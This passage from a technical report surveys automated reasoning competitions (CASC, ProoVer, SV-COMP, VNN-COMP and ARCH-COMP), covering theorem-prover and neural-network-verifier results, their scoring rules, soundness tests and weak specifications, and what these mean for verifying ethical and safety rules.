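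A smaller fall can have other causes. Suppose three of ten leading provers solve a problem, giving it a rating of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70. One of the three then improves so much on other problems that it overtakes four of the seven that fail. Those four no longer count as leading, so the rating drops to 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50, although no additional prover has solved the problem. Faster computers can also lower ratings.

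A cleaner way to measure progress is to run old and new versions of a prover on the same problems and computers. CASC does this by automatically entering the previous year's winners. In the 2024 results from TPTP, the prover Vampire 4.9 solved 463 of 500 higher-order problems, while the previous version solved 447.

### How CASC works

Twenty-three systems took part in the 2026 competition, held in Lisbon on 27 July. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, describes four divisions:

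- **Higher-order theorems:** prove a conjecture in higher-order logic (HOL).
- **First-order theorems:** prove a conjecture in first-order logic.
- **First-order non-theorems:** show that a conjecture does not follow, or that a set of axioms is consistent.
- **Unit equality:** prove that one equation follows from others.

The organisers choose problems at random from those rated between 0.21 and 0.99 for difficulty. Most provers would solve easier problems and probably none would solve harder ones, so neither would help rank the provers. A prover's score of 90% in a division therefore applies only to problems selected from this range, and is little guide to its success rate on a hospital's rules.

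Each prover works on one problem at a time, without human help and with the same settings for the whole division. Run logs from TPTP (2026) show a limit of 180 seconds per problem for both first-order and higher-order problems. Each prover runs on an eight-core processor, so it can use up to 24 minutes of computing time on a problem. The winner is the prover that solves the most problems with an acceptable proof or model, and average time breaks ties.

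The organisers also test for soundness. Before the competition, they give non-theorems to the provers in the theorem divisions and theorems to those in the non-theorem division. A prover that reports a proof of a non-theorem must be repaired or withdrawn. After the competition, they run the systems on the whole library. If they find a system unsound before publishing their report, they disqualify it unless someone can show that the fault did not affect its results. These tests can miss a fault that no library problem triggers.

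### Vampire's results

At the 2025 competition in Stuttgart, Vampire became the first prover to win all eight divisions, according to CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025). Its developers work mainly at universities in Vienna, Prague, Manchester and Southampton. The table uses TPTP's official results to show the number of problems solved.

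| Division in 2025 | Problems | Vampire 5.0 | Runner-up | Vampire 4.9 (from 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theorems | 500 | 449 | E: 395 | 455 |
| First-order theorems with arithmetic | 150 | 131 | iProver: 74 | 123 |
| First-order non-theorems with types | 150 | 110 | iProver: 86 | Not run |
| First-order theorems | 500 | 455 | E: 364 | 466 |
| Effectively propositional problems | 200 | 186 | iProver: 168 | Not run |
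| Unit equality | 300 | 263 | Twee: 258 | 258 |
| Problems from Isabelle | 1,000 | 434 | E: 429 | 441 |
| Problems set by entrants | 101 | 69 | E: 42 | 70 |

In CASC's first-order division, iProver solved 367 problems, three more than E, but ranked below E because it gave proofs for only 278 of them.

As the last column shows, the older Vampire solved more problems than the new one in four of the six divisions where both versions ran. Producing proofs may have slowed the new version, since the official results list no proofs from the old one in three of those four divisions. But in the Isabelle division, both versions gave a proof for every problem they solved, and the old one still solved seven more. Vampire clearly beat its rivals in 2025, but these figures are weak evidence that it had improved since 2024.

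TU Wien's *Huge success for VAMPIRE* claims that Vampire solved more problems than all its competitors combined, but this is not true of the plain totals. In the first-order division, E and iProver together solved 731 problems, counting twice any problem that both solved.

Vampire won every theorem-proving division again in 2026, "by a wide margin" according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). The competition had only four divisions that year because the organisers had dropped several, including arithmetic and the problems from Isabelle.

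### Are provers tuned to the library?

A prover's developers can test it on TPTP as often as they like, so its scores may partly reflect familiarity with the library. Modern provers depend heavily on such testing. E's developers tried about 1,615 search strategies on various versions of TPTP and included 420 of them. E checks each new problem for simple features, such as the number of formulas and whether they contain equations, and runs the strategies that worked best on similar problems. Vampire also relies on a portfolio of strategies. A set of ethical rules may not resemble anything in the library, and the strategies chosen for it could then be poor.

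Competition organisers share this concern. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar where panellists said that test problems often come from areas where existing tools already do well. They added that reusing the same problems encourages overfitting, and that a different mix of problems can change the ranking.

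CASC has several safeguards:

- Developers may not store information about individual problems or their solutions, and any machine learning must generalise beyond them.
- The organisers remove comments, shuffle the formulas and reverse some equations, which makes it harder for a prover to recognise a problem.
- They limit the number of very similar problems.
- They release the new version of TPTP only after the competition has started, and prefer problems that are new in that version until these make up half of each category.

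The last safeguard would be the strongest if there were enough new problems, but in 2025 only 43 of the 500 first-order problems were new, and five of the eight divisions had none. The official results allow a comparison between new and older problems.

| Prover | New problems solved (of 43) | Older problems solved (of 457) |
|---|---|---|
| Vampire 5.0 | 33 (77%) | 422 (92%) |
| CSI_Enigma | 30 (70%) | 372 (81%) |
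| iProver | 20 (47%) | 347 (76%) |
| E | 16 (37%) | 348 (76%) |

All four did worse on the new problems. Developers may have tuned them to the old problems, but the new ones may also have been harder, and they may have come from only a few sources. Another prover, cvc5, solved 16 of the 18 new problems with equations and none of the 25 without, while E solved one of the 18 and 15 of the 25. With so few problems and such lopsided results, nobody can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the kind of problem.

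The Equational Theories Project, which is separate from the competition, provides better evidence. Its task is to determine which of 4,694 short equations about a single operation, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, imply which others. That gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (Janota, 2025) reports that Vampire proved every implication that holds and refuted most of those that do not. Janota had Vampire attempt each question directly, even where the answer followed from earlier ones. A prover that had only adapted to individual library problems could not have done this. But the questions are short and very similar to each other, whereas a code of ethics may combine dozens of rules about many kinds of action.

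The same project also shows how much settings matter. *ATPs usage*, a draft about the project, describes problems that the much older Prover9 solved and Vampire did not, at least with the settings the researchers tried. Yet Prover9 solved only 119 of the 500 first-order problems in the 2025 competition. One proof originally took Prover9 several hours, but better settings cut the time to 0.2 seconds. An engineer with an unusual set of rules should therefore try several provers and settings before concluding that a proof is out of reach.

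### Checking the provers' proofs

CASC's organisers check the structure of each proof, for example that no step depends on itself, but this does not establish that every step follows from the steps it cites. A companion competition, ProoVer, first held in 2026, tests programs that check proofs. Its founders, Cailler and Guilloud, gave trust in provers' proofs as a reason for starting it (*The ProoVer Competition*, 2025).

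Each checker gets 50 valid proofs and 50 with deliberate errors, which Geoff Sutcliffe's announcement *ProoVer-2026* (2026) calls "evil" proofs. The checker has 30 seconds per proof. It may send some steps to an external prover, but only with the premises those steps cite. ProoVer's *Proof Structure* forbids the checker from proving the whole conjecture again, because a true conjecture can have a faulty proof.

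The checker has to verify certain steps itself, including skolemisation, which gives a name to something that an axiom says exists. For example, if an axiom states that every robot has a charger, a proof may use c(x) for the charger of robot x. Using plain c instead would imply that all the robots share one charger, and could lead to conclusions that don't follow from the axiom.

The scoring, set out in ProoVer's *System Design & Delivery*, heavily penalises false assurance:

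| Checker's answer | Valid proof | Faulty proof |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −10 |
| Reject | −1 | +2 |
| Don't know | 0 | 0 |

A perfect checker scores 150, and one that accepts everything scores −450. If a checker assigns probability p to a proof being valid, accepting the proof has an expected score of p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 10/11 (about 91%). If p is between two-thirds and 10/11, the best answer is "don't know", and if p is under two-thirds, it is better to reject the proof. This scoring suits safety work, where accepting a faulty proof usually does more harm than asking for another one.

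TU Wien Informatics reports that GAPT, from the same university, won the title of best proof checker. Accounts differ on which awards another checker, VaLeaDate, won. FORSYTE, the group that developed VaLeaDate, reports in *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) that the checker won an award for contributing benchmarks. TU Wien Informatics mentions that award and another for "Most Trustworthy Prover".

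### Competitions for program code

TPTP problems are logical formulas, whereas SV-COMP, another yearly competition, gives tools programs to verify. In 2025, according to Fichte and colleagues, it used 33,353 tasks in C and 674 in Java. The C tasks covered six specifications, such as that a program has no memory errors or that it always finishes. The 2026 edition added 254 tasks in a new format called SV-LIB, according to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026).

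The verifiers also produce "witnesses", which record evidence for their answers so that other tools can check them. Developers can tune their verifiers more than in CASC, because SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* includes a training phase in which they receive benchmark programs before the evaluation.

None of SV-COMP's six specifications is about ethics, but an engineer can express some ethical properties in the same way. For example, Drechsler and Plump's C program ranks actions by the priority of the rules they violate. An engineer could add a line that runs only if the program prefers the worse of two actions, then use a verifier to prove that the program never reaches it. Reachability is one of the six specifications, so the competition's results are relevant to this check, though a small ranking program would be much easier to verify than many of the competition's tasks.

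### Ethical and safety specifications

Because researchers can embed deontic logics in HOL, ethical reasoning benefits from improvements in general HOL provers. An engineer can give the same translated rules to a newer prover. The gain could be large, since in the 2025 higher-order division Vampire solved 449 problems and Leo-III, which LogiKEy's designers used, solved 242. No one knows how much of that advantage would carry over to ethical rules, because few problems in the library concern what people or machines ought to do.

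The 2025 division with problems from Isabelle is probably the closest to how LogiKEy's users work, since they call external provers from Isabelle/HOL. Vampire won the division with 43% of the 1,000 problems solved, far below its 90% in the main higher-order division. E solved 36 problems that no other prover solved, and cvc5 solved 13 such problems, so users gain from calling several provers at once.

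CASC only partly measures how well tools can show that a set of ethical rules is consistent. Its non-theorem divisions in 2025 and 2026 covered first-order logic but not higher-order logic.

The results are more relevant to simple safety rules. The robot example is an ordinary first-order problem that any leading prover should solve almost instantly. Rules about quantities are harder. In the arithmetic division, Vampire solved 94 of 100 problems about whole numbers but 37 of 50 about real numbers, which are needed for distances and speeds. The division does not test the differential equations used in proofs about moving vehicles.

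Researchers have already built some of what a normative problem library would need. TPTP has non-classical formats that let users specify a file's logic and include operators such as "necessarily". The LogiKEy data set, published in 2020, contains embeddings of deontic logics and worked examples, but these are Isabelle files without difficulty ratings. *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning* (Steen and Fuenmayor, 2022) connects TPTP to LegalRuleML, a standard format for legal rules. It defines a TPTP-based language for norms that does not commit the user to one deontic logic, translates parts of LegalRuleML into that language, and demonstrates the approach with three logics.

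Collecting such problems would be harder than collecting theorems of algebra, because the right answer can depend on the logic. The four data-protection statements are contradictory in standard deontic logic but consistent in system E. A library would have to list them as two problems with different answers, and a prover could get both right without anyone knowing which logic the company should use.

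## What do competitions show about verifying neural networks and physical systems?

Neural network verifiers have had a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Like CASC, it gives every tool the same problems, but it deducts points for wrong answers. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems.

### The rules of VNN-COMP

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks come in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, and the properties in VNN-LIB, a shared language like TPTP's. A version of VNN-LIB released in 2026 can express properties that involve more than one network.

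Ladner and colleagues describe the other rules for 2026. Entrants chose among three rented computers of equal cost, one with 64 virtual processors and two with fewer processors and a graphics card. Related instances form a benchmark, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote for it, and the separately scored extended track if at least one does.

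A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it gives no answer. Answering therefore raises its expected score only if its probability p of being right satisfies 10p > 150(1 − p), which means p must be above 93.75%.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If tools give different answers, a valid counterexample shows which is correct. If nobody finds one, a tool that reports a proof gets 10 points.

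Each tool's points on a benchmark are then rescaled so that the best tool gets 100, and negative totals become 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

### The 2026 results

The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows six of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
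| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, in second place, settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Their group also entered nnenum, an older verifier that has competed before. It scored 489.3 points and gave 58 wrong answers, although it entered only about half of the benchmarks and does not use a graphics card.

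Vibecheck mostly combines published methods, such as zonotopes and the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN, with a new program for splitting problems into cases. Its developers are experts and had years of public benchmarks to test it on, so the result is good evidence that experts can use AI to build a leading verifier quickly from known ideas. It is weaker evidence of what someone without their knowledge could do.

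SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered for comparison. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without ever splitting the problem into cases. It still settled 1,551 instances, or 46%. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs.

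More than half of SuperSimple's total came from one benchmark, safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances. SuperSimple also settled 149 of the 150 instances in a malware recognition benchmark, so researchers can no longer use that benchmark to distinguish a good verifier from a basic one.

### How the verifiers are tested

Verifiers can have bugs, and on most benchmarks a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this by including problems whose answers the designers know.

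The SAT ReLU benchmark is built from 3-SAT, the logic problem used to prove that neural network verification is NP-complete. Its designer generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, then turned each into a small network with a property that is false exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. CORA gave one wrong answer and SuperSimple gave 14.

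The other test, *SoundnessBench* (2024), hides counterexamples where a direct search is unlikely to find them. It uses networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else. If a verifier reports that the property holds despite a planted counterexample, the verifier must have a fault. *SoundnessBench* includes 206 planted counterexamples and revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and another well-known verifier, Marabou.

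VNN-COMP 2026 used 60 instances based on this idea. Each correct answer earned 10 points, and each incorrect answer lost 150. α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and one incorrectly, for 440 points. Vibecheck answered only 53, all correctly, and won the benchmark with 530.

Passing these tests is useful evidence, but both benchmarks use simple networks, so they would not reveal a bug in the code that handles attention layers, for example.

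The count of wrong answers also combines false proofs, which can mislead users, with invalid counterexamples, which users can detect by running the network once. The tool Agate had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepares them for output.

Wrong answers can change the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 safeNLP instances correctly, worth 9,630 points, but lost 12,900 points for 86 wrong answers and scored 0 on that benchmark. If it had given no answer instead of its 94 wrong answers overall, it would have scored about 1,866 in total and come third instead of fourth.

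#### Numerical tolerance

Rounding makes some counterexamples hard to judge. Suppose a property requires a network's output to stay below 1.5. A tool reports an input for which it computes an output of 1.50001, but the organisers' software computes 1.49996 for the same input. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the required conditions. This in effect changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another "refuted" it.

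In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers ran every network with the same software version. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got 10 points, but the counterexample could not be used to penalise a tool that had reported a proof.

Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. In an extended-track benchmark about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. The benchmark has 50 instances, so at least one must have been credited as both proved and refuted. None of the three tools lost points, presumably because of the tolerance rule.

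#### Proofs that nobody can refute

Under the rules, a tool that reports a proof gets credit unless the claim is shown to be wrong. SobolBox, whose claims may rest only on sampling, got credit for nine proofs on a benchmark about generated camera images, and no other tool got credit for more than eight. Two of SobolBox's other answers on that benchmark were wrong.

On a benchmark of two small vision transformers, the tool Act reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, reported 123. Act's proofs may all be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark's designers had removed the instances with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools.

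Because scores are relative, Act's result also lowered every other tool's score. α,β-CROWN got 61.5 points for its 123 proofs, but would have got 100 without Act in the competition.

### A benchmark about telling people they are talking to a machine

safeNLP is the benchmark closest to an ethical rule. Half of it concerns honesty. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, and a chatbot can comply only if it recognises the question, which people may phrase in many ways. The other half concerns medical queries, where bad advice could hurt someone.

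Each subject has its own network with 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and two outputs, or about 4,200 parameters. The designers suggest using such networks to screen messages before they reach a larger system.

Variants of a sentence change its letters, words or phrasing. A language model turns these variants into points, and the property requires the network to recognise every point in the smallest box around them.

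Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. The competition scores the verifier rather than the network, and a counterexample earns as many points as a proof, so the tools got full marks even though the networks violated 61% of the properties.

Those failures may occur at points that don't match any real sentence. Suppose a network had only two inputs, and two variants of a question gave the points (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5). The box around them also contains (0.2, 0.5), which might not match anything a person would write. A box with 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and most of them are probably far from any sentence.

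The specification is also too weak in that it only covers sentences the network should recognise. A network that classified every message as a question about being human would satisfy all the properties on that subject, and a chatbot that relied on it might announce that it is a machine when asked about the weather. Even if the network classified every message correctly, the chatbot might still not answer truthfully.

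### Networks that control physical systems

Most properties in VNN-COMP concern a single output from a network, while ARCH-COMP's category for neural-network controllers tests whether a controlled machine stays safe, or reaches a goal, over a period of time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) that were tried on 12 benchmarks. It calls the event a "friendly competition" and does not rank the tools. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

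| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another | Keep a safe gap for 5 seconds after the car in front starts to brake | All four tools proved it |
| Robot with an obstacle in its way | Avoid the obstacle and reach the goal | All four proved it for a controller trained for robustness, two for an ordinary one |
| Quadrotor drone | Rise to a set height and stay there | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
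| Aeroplane | Stay within limits on position and angle for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Settle upright in the middle of the track | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | Stay below a speed limit that depends on distance | No tool settled it |

Ten of the 12 benchmarks were settled by at least one tool, but in one of these, on avoiding aircraft collisions, the tools simplified the pilot's behaviour. The neural network controllers are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. Verification is hard because the tools must track the network and the physics together, and small overestimates build up.

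The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in the ten seconds the property covers. CORA verified the property only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting quantities to 40% of its original size. That leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original region, but CORA's results list the benchmark as verified, qualified only by an asterisk.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its curved speed limit. The starting states probably make it harder too. In the worst case, the spacecraft starts at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even a slight overestimate of its speed would make the proof fail. JuliaReach did find a proof when it halved the range of starting velocities in each direction.

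The robot benchmark shows that the way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on individual situations, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of situations. JuliaReach could verify only the controller trained on sets.

#### Different models, different answers

In a pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into the required range in time, while immrax found a violation. The controller updates its output 20 times a second and holds it steady in between. Because immrax cannot model this, it analyzed a model in which the controller reacts continuously. Both results can be right because they concern different system models.

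#### A requirement that no controller could meet

The collision-avoidance benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a simplified version of ACAS X with nine small networks. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. The vertical gap must be more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds. Three tools checked four rates of descent and found violations at the two fastest, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second.

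No advice could have satisfied the requirement in these cases, so the violations do not show that the networks gave bad advice. The strongest climb in the model accelerates the aircraft upwards at a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second that immediately pulls up this hard still loses 57 − 21.5 = 35.5 feet in two seconds. Even if it started 133 feet above the intruder, the gap would then be only 97.5 feet.

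At 25.5 feet per second, the best possible manoeuvre loses 29.5 feet in two seconds, so it also fails from the lowest starting height. The violations do not show a near collision, because the aircraft start 25 seconds apart horizontally and the pilot still has 23 seconds to restore the vertical gap.

### Measuring progress from year to year

VNN-COMP's scores are hard to compare between years because the benchmarks change. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 regular benchmarks for 2025, so the maximum score that year was 1,600 instead of 2,400. NeuralSAT fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, although the two competition reports list the same version of its code. Its rivals may have improved, but the new benchmarks or the stricter check on counterexamples could also explain the fall.

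ARCH-COMP makes this comparison easier because it reused the previous year's benchmarks and hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools, four of which returned in 2026. Those four settled essentially the same problems as before, but JuliaReach became much faster, largely because its developers reorganised its code. For example, one of its double-pendulum proofs took 14 minutes instead of 40.

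The drawback of keeping the same problems is that tools eventually solve them all. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and nine settled every instance of a benchmark about steering an aircraft on a taxiway. A newer benchmark of image classifiers is harder. Its designer deliberately included instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the best tool settled 38 of 60.

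The Relusplitter benchmark makes existing verification problems harder by rewriting the network without changing the function it computes. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 of its instances.

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as their difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and entrants have a reason to vote for problems their tools can handle. There is no sign that this decided the result, since α,β-CROWN failed to win three of the seven benchmarks its team proposed. But the winner may not be the best choice for a user whose network resembles none of the 24.

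The scoring weights can also mislead. Every benchmark is worth up to 100 points, so each of the 12 instances about safety certificates for controllers counts as much as 90 safeNLP instances. A raw count of settled instances would instead give too much weight to safeNLP, which makes up almost a third of the total.

Ladner and colleagues suggest changes for future competitions, including benchmarks designed to track progress, less tuning of tools to each benchmark, and stricter tests of soundness. The organisers also plan to explore judging tools against the correct answer where the benchmark designers know it.

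Requiring a checkable proof for every property that a tool reports as true, which is their longer-term goal, would make the biggest difference. Act would have to supply proofs for its 200 claims about vision transformers, and SobolBox could no longer earn credit by sampling. The organisers would also need a checker they can trust. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built one in the theorem prover Imandra and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

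Mandatory proofs would not reveal poor specifications like those of safeNLP and VerticalCAS. Benchmark designers could look for such faults before submission by testing each specification on a network that always gives the same answer and checking that at least one controller could satisfy it.
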